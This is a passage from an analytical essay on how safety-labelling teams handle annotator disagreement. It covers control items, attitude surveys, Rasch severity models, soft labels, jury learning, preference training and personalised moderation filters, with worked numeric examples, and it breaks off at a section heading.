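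Adding controls that are plainly harmful would stop people from passing by always choosing "safe". But it would also mix two kinds of failure, because an annotator may miss an explicit threat through inattention or mark it safe because he likes it. A team could tell these apart by using matched controls, with the same threat aimed at different groups. Someone who isn't reading will miss the threats more or less at random, so someone who flags the threat against every group except one has been reading closely.

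Even then, unequal treatment doesn't prove prejudice. In research by Roussos and Dovidio, people with little prejudice judged an act more severely when its target was Black than when the target was White. They may have thought that a group's history makes some attacks worse. To decide which differences in treatment are unfair, the team needs a view about which groups face the greater harm, which it can't get from the controls.

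Showing annotators the same item twice, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest, catches some slips, but it doesn't catch a consistent bigot, someone who always presses "safe", or someone who doesn't know a coded insult and reads it as innocent both times.

Asking annotators to explain their labels should make the reasons for dissent easier to tell apart, and it probably does when the cause is a misreading. If a post uses a gardening term as an insult and an annotator writes that the post is about gardening, the team can see that the annotator missed the insult. If an annotator explains what a dialect phrase means, the team can check that meaning with other speakers.

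Yet existing forms tend to collect the least explanation for the labels at the centre of the objection, those marking content as not harmful. DIVE's annotators supplied 5,372 written comments. The form asked them why an image might be harmful or, if they were unsure, why they were unsure. Annotators who chose "not at all harmful" only had to confirm their answer.

A team that already asks annotators separately about harm and about what a system may show could also ask what the post means and whether they agree with it. The first question would expose many misreadings. Only the second addresses approval directly, so it is the one annotators have most reason to answer dishonestly. Few paid annotators will write that they want a minority gone if they expect to lose work over it. They can say instead that the post was a joke, or that they believe in free speech. Honest answers would still give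 a minimum number of labels that endorse harm, which no one has now.

Someone also has to judge the annotators' explanations. A reader who accepts "this is how we talk" from one annotator but rejects "this is only a joke" from another is relying on an opinion about which post was harmless. That is reasonable when outside evidence supports the opinion, such as other speakers' accounts of the phrase. The reasoning is circular when the reader rejects an explanation because the label disagrees with the majority.

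### Attitude surveys

Sap and colleagues recommend that teams measure annotators' attitudes and publish the scores with the dataset. In their second study they cut each scale to a single question, so measuring attitudes this way takes little effort. With these scores, a later researcher could check whether people who label attacks on a group as safe also tend to resent that group, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

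Knowing annotators' attitudes also helps show which views a finished system's output resembles. Sap and colleagues compared their annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with racism ratings from annotators with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with ratings from the other annotators (0.17). The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers called the analysis a pilot. The result gives developers a reason to run the same check on their own systems, but it is weak evidence for judging Perspective API.

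An attitude score is a poor guide to any single label. Even in the first study, racist beliefs explained only about a third of the differences between annotators' average ratings. Some high scorers rated the anti-Black posts as racist, and some low scorers didn't. A team that discarded every "safe" label from high scorers would lose correct labels on posts unrelated to race and on some posts about race.

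Choosing a scale also involves judgment. The scale for racist beliefs counts denying racial inequality as a racist belief. Many people would defend that choice, but it is a moral and political position, and an annotator who rejected it could fairly say that the team had defined him as prejudiced before he labelled anything. The reasoning becomes circular if a team first picks attitudes because they correlate with low harm ratings, then cites those attitudes as proof that the low ratings are wrong. To avoid this, the team needs a reason to distrust the attitude that doesn't depend on the labels.

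Sap and colleagues note that several hate speech datasets used crowd workers chosen for their liberal views. This may well have reduced the number of labels that excused racism. But in *PluriHarms*, liberals rated prompts as less harmful than conservatives did, so a panel chosen to be strict about racist posts could be lenient about other things.

### Statistical models of annotator severity

A team that can't ask annotators follow-up questions can still study the pattern of their answers. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* for 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They had 11,143 American annotators answer ten questions about each comment they saw, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanised people or called for violence. They used the answers to place every comment on a scale from support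 for a group to calls for genocide.

Their method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare candidates marked by strict and lenient graders. It is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For an answer k on a question's scale, compared with the next milder answer, the model says

log odds = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, so a question about genocide has a higher δ than one about disrespect. The term τ is the extra step needed to choose answer k over the milder one. The annotator's own contribution is α, called severity. The name is confusing because an annotator with high severity has a high threshold for hatefulness and is therefore less likely to call a comment hateful (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*).

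Suppose a question has only two answers, and ignore τ. If a comment's hatefulness exceeds the question's demand by 1, an annotator with a severity of 0 will say yes about 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 2 about 27% of the time. A "no" from the second annotator is therefore expected, and the model accounts for this when it estimates the comment's hatefulness. Two annotators can disagree constantly and both be useful, provided that each is consistent. Kennedy and colleagues regard consistency as more important than agreement.

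To estimate severity, the team needed annotators whose work overlapped. Each person labelled 26 comments. Six came from a common reference set, and the researchers distributed the other 20 so that shared comments linked the annotators. This let them compare two people who had never judged the same comment outside the reference set.

The model detects carelessness that simple controls would miss. An annotator who labels mild rudeness hateful but accepts calls for murder doesn't fit any level of severity, and Kennedy and colleagues used measures of fit, among other signs, to remove annotators whose labels seemed poor. The model also identifies annotators who are consistently lenient. That may be all a team needs to know about them, since their labels still help to rank comments once the model has adjusted for their high threshold.

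Selective leniency is harder to handle. The man who wants a particular minority gone may label all other posts much as other annotators do. His overall severity would then look normal, and his answers on posts about that minority would look like errors. The same would be true of a woman who is lenient only about posts in her own dialect, because the model has no information about why either of them departs from the pattern. If the team discards annotators who fit the model badly, it may lose both.

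Researchers can look for selective leniency by fitting the model separately to posts about each group. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) does this for eight social groups, giving each annotator eight scores. In testing, such a score would measure ability, because each question is assumed to have a right answer. The researchers assumed no right answers about hate, so they called the score a tendency to detect hate speech. That name is accurate, since a low score for posts about one group means that the annotator reports less hate there than other people do. The score doesn't show whether he is prejudiced or well informed.

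Sachdeva and Boudol use a related test to see whether language models judge posts differently depending on the group they target. Such patterns are fairly easy to detect in a language model because it will label thousands of comments, but Kennedy and colleagues' annotators labelled only 26 each. If three of those concerned a given minority, someone with an even chance of calling each one hateful would label none of them hateful one time in eight. With so few labels from each person, a team could describe how a large set of annotators behaves, but it couldn't responsibly accuse one annotator of judging a group differently.

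These models are circular in how they estimate θ, a comment's hatefulness. With no independent measure of it, they infer it from the same annotators whose severity they are estimating. If most of the annotators are lenient about comments attacking one minority, those comments will receive lower scores. Annotators who share the prejudice will then fit the model well, and a member of the minority who objects will look oversensitive. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem when they warn that annotators can agree reliably on a biased assessment.

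A team can avoid this circularity by having people with relevant knowledge decide how hateful a few dozen reference comments are, then measuring everyone else against those scores. The model would then show which annotators depart from that standard, on posts about which groups, and by how much. The team could ask those annotators what they thought the posts meant, but only while they were still working on the project. Kennedy and colleagues' annotators labelled the comments in August and September 2019, so it is too late to ask them.

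## What happens when a shared model learns from disagreement about safety

Developers often have to train one model for all their users without knowing why annotators disagreed. Even if they keep every label, the model must still either block a post or let it through. The way developers turn the labels into that decision matters a great deal, as an example with ten annotators shows.

### Ten annotators and three posts

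Three of the ten annotators belong to a minority. Post X insults that minority in code. The three recognise the insult and label the post unsafe, while the other seven have never come across it and label the post safe. Post Y calls for violence. Eight annotators label it unsafe, and two label it safe because they approve of the violence. In post Z, a member of the minority greets a friend with a slur that the group has reclaimed. The three minority annotators label it safe, and the other seven label it unsafe.

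Assume that X and Y really are harmful and Z isn't, so a filter should block the first two and allow the third. The table shows what a filter would do under several rules if it reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly.

| Rule | X: 3 of 10 say unsafe | Y: 8 of 10 say unsafe | Z: 7 of 10 say unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Allow (wrong) | Block | Block (wrong) |
| Block if anyone says unsafe | Block | Block | Block (wrong) |
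| Soft label, block from 0.5 | Allow (wrong) | Block | Block (wrong) |
| Soft label, block from 0.75 | Allow (wrong) | Block | Allow |
| Majority of the three minority members | Block | Depends on who approves | Allow |

The soft labels are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block X, but it would also block Z. Any rule under which extra "unsafe" labels can only make blocking more likely has the same problem, because X has three such labels and Z has seven.

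A rule could block posts with three or eight "unsafe" labels but allow posts with seven. It would handle these three posts correctly but fail on a fourth, a harmless joke in the minority's dialect that three of the seven outsiders misread as unsafe. The joke has the same count as X but should be allowed, so no rule based only on counts can get both right.

The panel of three does well on X and Z because the developer took into account who gave each label, which the counts leave out. Its verdict on Y depends on who the two approving annotators are. If both are outsiders, the panel unanimously calls Y unsafe. But if Y calls for violence against some other group and the two who approve are panel members, the panel would allow it by two votes to one. It would also miss an insult that only one of its members knew.

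If the team announced beforehand that it wouldn't train on approval of violence, it can drop the two "safe" labels on Y, which raises the post's soft label from 0.8 to 1. This moral limit doesn't help with X or Z, where the mistaken annotators lacked knowledge and didn't approve of anything harmful. For those posts, the team needs better-informed annotators.

### Training on soft labels

A classifier outputs a probability p that a post is unsafe. When a developer trains it on soft labels, the usual loss, which training tries to make small, is

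loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

where q is the share of annotators who said "unsafe". The loss is smallest when p equals q. For post X, where q is 0.3, an output of 0.3 gives a loss of about 0.61, and an output of 0.01 gives about 1.39. A developer who trained on the majority label would set q to 0 and push the output towards 0, as if X were a question about the weather.

Copying X into the training data ten times, once with each annotator's label, gives the same average loss as training on its soft label. A classifier therefore learns the same thing from soft labels as from the simplest form of strong perspectivism. Neither method gives the classifier the annotators' identities, so X and the misread joke still have the same target.

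Some developers use soft labels only as a supplement. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes a model that Fornaciari and colleagues trained on both the single accepted label and the soft label. They added the soft label to make the model less overconfident about ambiguous items. A model trained this way may still give the majority's answer on X, but with less confidence.

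A few approving annotators can also affect posts they never saw, because a classifier learns patterns and applies them to new text. Suppose two annotators in ten approve of threats against one minority, and nobody approves of threats against anyone else. The classifier will learn to give threats against that minority a harm score of about 0.8 and other threats a score near 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter will block both. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms, the filter will let through threats against that minority but still block the same threats against everyone else.

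The same mechanism can protect people. Coded insults would score about 0.3, and a developer can look more closely at posts with scores like that. Majority labels would have removed this sign of possible harm before training began.

### Predicting individual annotators

An older family of methods assumes that each item has one hidden correct label. One such model, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together. Xu and Jurgens explain that this kind of model attributes disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than to ambiguous items. In the example, the three minority members disagree with the other seven on both X and Z, so the method would tend to rate them as unreliable and give their labels less weight.

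Later methods drop the hidden label and predict the label each annotator would give. One design uses a shared network to turn a post x into a list of numbers, h = f(x), and a separate output layer for each annotator j to predict that person's label from h. Training minimizes the total error over the labels people actually gave, so the shared network learns about language from everyone's labels while each output layer learns one person's labeling habits.

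Separate layers become unwieldy with thousands of annotators, many of whom label only a few items. Another design therefore represents each annotator by a learned list of numbers, e, called an embedding, and uses one output layer for everybody:

P(unsafe) = g(h, e)

A shared model can predict different labels for the same post, depending on the annotator. If an annotator has labelled only a few posts, the model can still use what it has learned from annotators with similar labelling habits.

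Even a perfect model of this kind would give the developer ten predicted labels for each new post, and she would still have to combine them. If she took a majority vote, she would make the same mistakes on X and Z as before. But the model predicts each annotator's label separately, so she can decide after training which predictions to use. She could also apply each user's predicted label to what that user sees, though a shared model has to serve people who would choose differently.

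Gordon and colleagues made this choice explicit in 2022 with a method called jury learning. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and the model predicts how its members would vote. The model combines information about the text, the annotator and the annotator's characteristics. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, describe the method as treating classification like recommendation, much as a film website predicts how a particular viewer will rate a film.

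A mixed jury can do better than the panel of three. Suppose the developer seats twelve jurors, and the model predicts that minority members and outsiders will vote in the same proportions as the ten annotators did. With seven minority jurors, the jury allows Z and blocks both X and Y, regardless of which two annotators approved Y. Even if both belong to the minority, two-thirds of the seven minority jurors would vote "safe", which is fewer than five votes out of twelve. With ten minority jurors, the same proportion would produce between six and seven "safe" votes, and the jury would allow Y.

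Seven seats work here because the example came with the right answers. A real developer has to choose the jury without knowing those answers, and a jury suited to one minority's language may know little about another's. But the developer can publish the jury's make-up, which gives people something specific to object to.

Another method chooses the relevant people separately for each post. In 2023, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein proposed estimating which group a text targets and then predicting how members of that group would rate it. This avoids one of the panel's failures. If Y calls for violence against another group, the model predicts how that group's members would rate it instead of relying on the two panel members who approve. The targeted group's ratings are more likely to reflect the danger.

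The method depends on identifying the target, which is hardest for posts like X. A model that hasn't learned the coded insult may fail to identify the target, as the seven outsiders did. Some dangerous material, such as instructions for self-harm, may have no target group. Members of a group also differ, so demographic information may improve predictions only slightly, as Xu and Jurgens warn. Villate-Castillo and colleagues add that this information is sensitive and often unavailable.

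### Which annotators the models predict badly

If a developer relies on predicted labels, it matters whether the predictions are equally good for everyone. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, some covering hate speech or abuse and others covering politeness or sentiment. The researchers held back 5% of the labels in each dataset and measured how well the algorithms predicted them.

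The researchers gave each annotator a disagreement score. For every text the annotator had labelled, they calculated the share of other annotators who chose a different label, then averaged these shares. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators with higher scores. Each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with an increase in squared error of 0.025, measured as a fraction of the squared range of the scale.

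On a scale from 0 to 100, this effect would add 250 to the squared error. If predictions for an average annotator were typically off by 20 points, predictions for someone whose level of dissent was one standard deviation above average would be off by about 25. The models predict dissenters' ratings noticeably less well, though they don't ignore them.

If the two people who approve of violence in the ten-annotator example are outsiders, each of the three minority members has a disagreement score of 0.59, those two each score 0.52, and the other five outsiders each score 0.30. On the pattern that Lowmanstone and colleagues found, the models would tend to do worst on the minority members, whose knowledge the developer most needs. They would do slightly better on the two who approve of violence, because those two agree with most other annotators on X and Z.

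The study is correlational, and carelessness may explain part of the result. An annotator who presses buttons at random will disagree with others and be impossible to predict. Xu and Jurgens cite research by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect model would make some errors. But an annotator who dissents consistently might be fairly easy to predict. None of the algorithms used demographic information, so the study doesn't test jury learning or target-group modelling as their creators designed them.

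Lowmanstone and colleagues had also expected worse predictions for people who labelled less, but they found no significant effect. Extra labels from the three minority members might therefore not be enough to close the gap, although the researchers didn't test this. They suggest that dataset creators who want accurate predictions could write guidelines that increase agreement. That is reasonable if the task is unclear, but stricter guidelines can also increase agreement without improving the labels, for instance if the three learn to ignore what they know about an insult.

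### From a preference to a chatbot's answer

A filter has a threshold that a developer can inspect and change. When developers use judgments of harm to train a chatbot itself, it is harder to see what becomes of a minority view. Annotators usually compare two answers, A and B, and a reward model learns a score r for each. In the standard formula, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

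If 80% of annotators prefer A, the reward model's scores fit best when they differ by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. If 99% preferred A, the difference would be about 4.6. The size of the difference therefore reflects how large the minority was.

The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty uses a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, called KL divergence, and a number β sets its strength. If training works perfectly, the final odds are

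odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer. With β at 1, the final odds are 4 to 1, so B appears 20% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are 4 to the tenth power, or 1,048,576, to 1, so B appears about once in a million answers. The reward model is identical in both cases, so even in the second, a developer could truthfully say that it preserves the minority's preference, although users will almost never see that preference in the chatbot's answers.

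Actual training won't match these figures exactly, and the developer can change how the chatbot chooses its words. If it always takes the most likely next word, B may never appear, even when β is 1.

It also isn't obvious that B should appear 20% of the time. Suppose A refuses to encourage violence, B encourages it, and annotators favor A eight to two, the same split as on Y. If the chatbot reproduces that split, it will encourage violence for one in five users who ask. The eight annotators have good reason to object, and the other two still won't reliably get the answers they want.

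Matching proportions also fails on coded insults. If three in ten annotators prefer an answer without the insult and seven prefer one with it, a chatbot that reproduced the split would use the insult 70% of the time. That is a poor way to respect the view of the three, who wanted it to stop using the insult.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that representing differences doesn't determine what a system should do with them. Developers can weight people by their share of the population, look for consensus, choose a view at random, or use a max-min rule, which favours the outcome that is best for whoever does worst. Each method reflects a different moral priority.

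A max-min rule could protect the three minority members from the coded insult, since they lose most if the chatbot uses it. But its effect depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If she counts the two who approve of violence as a group, their dissatisfaction with a chatbot that never encourages violence also counts under the rule. The same paper accepts that a pluralistic system needn't support every preference, and recommends that researchers report what they constrain, who defines the constraint, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

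### Whether keeping every rating makes a model less toxic

Perspectivists can point to an experiment in which keeping disagreement seemed to make chatbots safer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs. They rated toxicity, among other qualities, on a five-point scale. The definition of toxicity covered rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on groups.

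The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets that each handled disagreement differently. They then fine-tuned seven small and medium-sized models using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Most were "uncensored" versions, so they started with few safeguards. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

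| How the team handled disagreement | Average change in toxicity from the unadjusted models |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, while majority vote reduced it by 0.158. The first reduction is about 53% larger, which doesn't mean that the resulting models were 53% less toxic. The difference of 0.084 is still a sizeable improvement. For comparison, models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

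Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives improves safety. But averaging, which gives each item one rating and discards the differences between people, did almost as well as keeping every rating. This makes it hard to credit the improvement to preserving disagreement in particular. Both methods take into account how strongly people felt, which a majority vote can lose.

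Majority vote was also a weak baseline. With about three people choosing among five answers, there is often no majority. If one person chooses "disagree", another "neutral" and a third "agree", the researchers break the tie at random. This may be why majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. A vote among ten people with two options would be a fairer test of the method that safety teams commonly use.

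The training sets probably differed in size as well. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the pairs, so a set containing only unanimous items would be small, which may explain its poor result. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many ratings as keeping one per pair. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but report no similar adjustment when they compared ways of handling disagreement.

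Another of their comparisons favours perspectivism. When they kept everyone's ratings but reduced the scale from five options to two, toxicity fell by 0.198. This was a smaller drop than with five options, so detail about strength of feeling matters, but a larger drop than majority vote achieved with all five. Keeping several ratings per item seems to have helped, though the benefit may have come from the minority's views or from the additional data.

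None of this shows that minority views affected the models' behaviour. The researchers tested the models with settings that always select the most likely next word, so a view that training had preserved as a 20% chance could easily disappear from the output. They also measured average toxicity, which can fall even if a model keeps using an insult that only a few people recognise. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' scores about 85% of the time on 50 responses, but such a small sample might not include any of these insults.

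The experiment also can't show whether it was wise to keep ratings from people who approved of a harmful response, because the team didn't ask participants for their reasons. Such ratings may have been too rare to matter, or they may have reduced the improvement. A direct test would compare how models trained with and without "safe" labels on explicit threats respond to threats against each group.

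Safety labels can also give a model contradictory training, however a team combines them. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2024) examined safety datasets annotated by several demographically diverse people and found that the labels contradicted one another. Existing methods of reconciling the labels didn't remove the contradictions. A model may learn that one coded insult is harmful and a nearly identical one is harmless, because a different mix of people labeled each.

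Yang and colleagues also found that aggregation erases differences between people who belong to several groups at once. For instance, Black women may judge a remark differently from both Black men and white women. If the minority panel in the example had two men and one woman, the men could outvote her on an insult aimed at women of that minority, and a developer who looked only at ethnicity would think the panel had represented her. Yang and colleagues suggest using measures of social welfare to see which minorities an aggregation method disadvantages. This would help developers notice the problem, but they would still have to decide whether a particular loss is unfair.

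### Sending disputed items to people

A developer doesn't have to give every disputed post to a model. Villate-Castillo and colleagues built a system that refers some online comments to human moderators. From the Civil Comments platform, they selected about 388,000 comments that at least ten annotators had labelled, and trained one network to make two predictions. The first is whether the majority would call a comment toxic. The second is how much annotators would disagree, which they calculate as

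d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

where a is the share who call it toxic. Unanimity gives 0 and an even split gives 1. If "unsafe" takes the place of "toxic", posts X and Z each score 0.6 and post Y scores 0.4. A moderator who set the limit at 0.5 would personally review the coded insult and the reclaimed slur, while the system blocked the call to violence. This is the division of labour the example seems to need.

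The system also allows for errors in its own predictions, using a method called conformal prediction. For each labelled comment held out of training, the researchers calculate 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. They then find a value q such that about 90% of these results are at or below it. For a new comment, the system keeps every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

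Suppose q is 0.65, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.35 to remain. If the model gives a comment a 0.9 chance of being toxic, only "toxic" remains and the system can act on it. If the chance is 0.6, both "toxic" and "not toxic" remain, so the comment goes to a moderator. The remaining labels will include the correct one about 90% of the time if new comments resemble the ones the researchers used to find q.

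That guarantee offers limited reassurance because it counts the majority's label as correct. A system that confidently passes X still meets the guarantee. The separate prediction of disagreement is important because the system can use it to send X to a person, even when the model predicts the majority's label with high confidence.

The system puts a similar margin of error around its prediction of disagreement and refers a comment if the upper end is above the moderator's limit. The predictions were wrong by about 0.17 on average, so they can't reliably separate a score of 0.4 from one of 0.6. A moderator who wanted to catch X and Z would probably have to review many comments like Y as well.

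With the best-performing versions of the method, the model's prediction differed from the majority label on about 41% of the comments that the system referred because both labels remained. The other 59% would be unnecessary referrals by that standard, though some may have been cases like X, in which the model and the majority were both wrong. Teaching the network to predict disagreement improved its toxicity predictions only slightly. The stronger argument for it is that moderators can choose how much disagreement should trigger a review.

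They can't set that limit very low, because on the five-point scale that Ali and colleagues used, a team would have had to review about 85% of items to cover every disagreement. A high limit saves work but misses harms that only one or two annotators recognise. No limit helps when all ten miss an insult, because their disagreement score is 0. Annotators who approve of a harmful post can cause the opposite problem, as they could with Aroyo and Welty's clarity score. If four of the ten approved of Y, an explicit call to violence, its disagreement score would rise to 0.8, and the system would send it for review unless a declared limit let the system block it.

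Human review also depends on the reviewer. A moderator who knows no more than the seven outsiders will pass X and block Z, and the mistakes will look more authoritative because a person has checked them. Trust and safety experts aren't necessarily the right reviewers, since Wang and colleagues found that experts' labels differ systematically from those of crowd workers. For X and Z, the team needs someone who knows the minority's language and can explain what the words mean, so that others can check the explanation.

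A chatbot usually can't wait for a moderator before it replies, so its developer has to use human review earlier, on the training data. She could ask informed reviewers to settle X and Z and apply a declared limit to Y, then train the model on the results. She could still keep all ten original labels on file, in case a reviewer was wrong.

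## Whether personal safety settings avoid the problem

A shared filter makes one decision for all its users, so it has to go against what some of them want. Personal filters seem to remove this difficulty. In the example with ten annotators, the three minority members could hide the coded insult and read the friendly greeting, whatever the other seven preferred, and no developer would have to combine their labels. But the two annotators who approve of violence would also get personal filters, which would let through the post that calls for it.

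### Fitting a filter to one person

The most direct way to fit a safety model to a user is to show it her past labels. With a large language model, this may need no training. The developer lists items and her labels in the model's instructions, then asks it to predict how she would label a new one. The developer can also have a model condense her labels into a short description of her values and predict from that description.

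Some systems work from facts about the user instead. In *PSG-Agent* (2025), a language model fills in a profile from the user's chat history and current request. The system then estimates several kinds of harm, combines them into a risk score from 0 to 100, and allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses it but offers an alternative, or refuses it outright. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on systems that make recommendations in conversation, gives horror films and non-halal food as examples of content that suits some people and not others, depending on their age, culture or history of trauma. These profiles can lead a system to protect a user from something she considers harmless, because only a filter fitted to her own labels is based on her view of harm.

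Li and colleagues tested such filters with the 100 people who had rated their 150 chatbot prompts. For each person, they gave a model 100 of the ratings and had it predict the other 50. For comparison, they fitted the model to everyone's average ratings and checked its predictions against the same person's answers. The table shows the average error on the 0-to-100 scale. SafetyAnalyst is a specialised safety model that weighs the possible harms and benefits of answering a prompt.

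| Model and method | Fitted to the individual | Fitted to the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shown 100 ratings | 19.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5, shown 100 ratings | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1, given a description of values | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| SafetyAnalyst, with fitted weights | 31.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1's error was about 23% smaller when the team showed it a person's own ratings instead of the averages. Showing it the averages was hardly better than showing it no ratings, which left it off by 26.3 points. WildGuard, a filter that the team didn't fit to any individual, was off by 40.3 points, slightly worse than random guessing. Part of that error came from counting WildGuard's yes-or-no answers as 0 or 100. When the team used its probabilities instead, the error fell to 36.4 points.

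Part of the gain from personal ratings may come from how people use the scale rather than from their values. If someone never rates anything above 60, a model can predict her ratings better once it has some of her earlier ones, even if she ranks the prompts exactly as everyone else does. The written descriptions, which would probably omit such habits, brought less than half the improvement. Li and colleagues think the descriptions also miss some of what drives people's judgments. Either way, an error of nearly 20 points is large for a filter, because most of the prompts were near the middle of the scale, where a difference of that size could easily change whether the filter blocks a prompt.

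Li and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted ratings, and didn't study what a chatbot should do for someone who rates a dangerous request as harmless. Their participants judged messages that somebody else might send, but a personal filter would usually rely on the sender's own views. One request in the team's pool was for the most common ways people obtain guns illegally. A user who hopes to buy a gun illegally has a reason to rate that request harmless, especially if he knows his ratings control the filter.

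### A filter that learns from what users leave alone

The framework in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* keeps a separate threshold for each user on ten dimensions, including insult, violence and genocide. A language model acting as manager sends each post to one to three other models, instructed to judge it as a sociologist, a linguist or a psychologist, and gives them the user's sensitivity. If their judgments differ, the manager can call on another model that imitates the user. A final model combines the judgments and decides whether to hide the post.

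The thresholds change with the user's feedback. When she flags a post as hateful, the system lowers any threshold that was above the post's severity score. When she leaves a post unflagged, it raises any threshold that the score exceeds by more than 0.1. In both cases the rule is

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × severity score

where α falls from about 0.3 for a new user to 0.1 after 100 posts. Suppose an established user has a threshold of 0.3 for violence and leaves a post scoring 0.9 unflagged. Her threshold rises to 0.36. After ten such posts it is about 0.69.

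A user may leave violent posts unflagged because she approves of them, isn't paying attention, or is tired of flagging. The system treats all three as tolerance and shows her more violence. A user who likes calls for genocide can also raise his threshold for them by leaving them unflagged.

The researchers tested the framework on social media comments collected by Kennedy and colleagues. They chose 100 annotators, ranging from very strict to very lenient, who had each labelled 10 to 25 comments, and built profiles from them. They scored each filter with macro F1, which is high only if the filter catches what a user calls hateful and leaves the rest alone. A filter with one cut-off for everybody scored 61.8%, a single model that received the user's profile scored 74.5%, and the full framework scored 81.5%.

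A universal cut-off was bound to suit this group poorly, because more than a third of the annotators were very strict or very lenient. BERTweet, an older classifier with no personal settings, scored 80.5% on the same dataset. That figure comes from another team's paper, so the two tests may not be comparable, but it makes the advantage of personalisation look less certain.

Almost all the full framework's mistakes were also false alarms. It caught 750 of the 752 comments that the annotators had called hateful, but it wrongly flagged 311 of the 950 others, about a third. The researchers defend this by arguing that seeing hateful material hurts users more than losing some harmless posts. That is a value judgment, and some of the more lenient users would presumably disagree with it.

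The researchers count every annotation as valid, so they can't record that an annotator was wrong to excuse something. If one of the 17 very lenient annotators called a threat neutral, a filter that hid the threat from him would score lower. The researchers report no separate results for such cases. They propose that the platform enforce baseline safety standards and leave only highly contextual cases to users, but their experiments didn't test this. They describe the arrangement for severe toxicity as "opt-out", which ordinarily means that users can switch the protection off, although the rest of the proposal suggests that they couldn't.

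### When a personal setting is appropriate

Fleisig and colleagues objected in 2024 that personalisation changes the moral question without removing it. A developer no longer has to choose whose view prevails, but must decide "whether and when personalization is appropriate". Fleisig and colleagues accept a system that explains science differently to students at different levels, but they worry that the same technique could support misinformation that a user believes.

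Someone who favours personal settings could accept this and still consider them progress, because developers have fewer disputes to settle if users choose how much swearing or gore they see. That is a gain, but developers have to know which disputes users can settle for themselves.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes "bounded personalization", which limits what a system may adapt to each user. It may adapt its style, tone and level of detail, since these mainly affect the user. It may adapt on value-laden or sensitive topics only with safeguards. Accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms third parties must stay the same for everyone.

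Gârbacea also claims that personalisation can help users with unusual preferences without making the majority worse off. That is plausible for the length of an answer, but it fails when a user wants a threatening message, because the message makes that user better off and its recipient, who may not even use the system, worse off.

Gârbacea is inconsistent about harm to users themselves. In a summary table, the list of things that must stay fixed includes only content that harms third parties, but the accompanying text adds content that could harm users. Developers who followed the text would have to rule out some of the most plausible uses of personal settings.

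### Harm to the person who sees the content

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, interviewed 12 people who found ordinary posts distressing. A friend's pregnancy announcement devastated one woman who had recently had a miscarriage. A man recovering from binge-eating disorder wanted to see his friends' photographs without the food in them. Another participant, with a severe phobia of centipedes, saw a picture of one, threw the phone before thinking and broke it.

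Keeping every annotator's label would do little for these people. Annotators would probably all label a pregnancy announcement safe, leaving no minority view to preserve. A personal setting could still help the woman, because it depends on what she says about herself.

Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built a browser extension that lets users describe what they want to avoid. It changes only that part of a post, for instance by blurring it, rewriting the text or turning a photograph of a meal into something like an impressionist painting. People who tried it on their Reddit feeds reported feeling safer and more in control. The friend's announcement stays up for everyone else. If the woman's setting hides too much, she is the person most affected, and she can change it.

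The case for letting people remove protection is weaker, even when they are the only ones at risk. A horror fan can reasonably ask for more graphic violence, but a person in a suicidal crisis might ask a chatbot to drop its limits on self-harm, and that request would be poor evidence of what they would want a week later. Gârbacea sensibly lists vulnerable people among the cases that need safeguards.

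Rashed and Jahanbakhsh limit their proposal to lawful content. They assume that platforms must remove clearly illegal material, including direct and credible incitement to violence, so their extension already relies on a common minimum.

### Harm to other people

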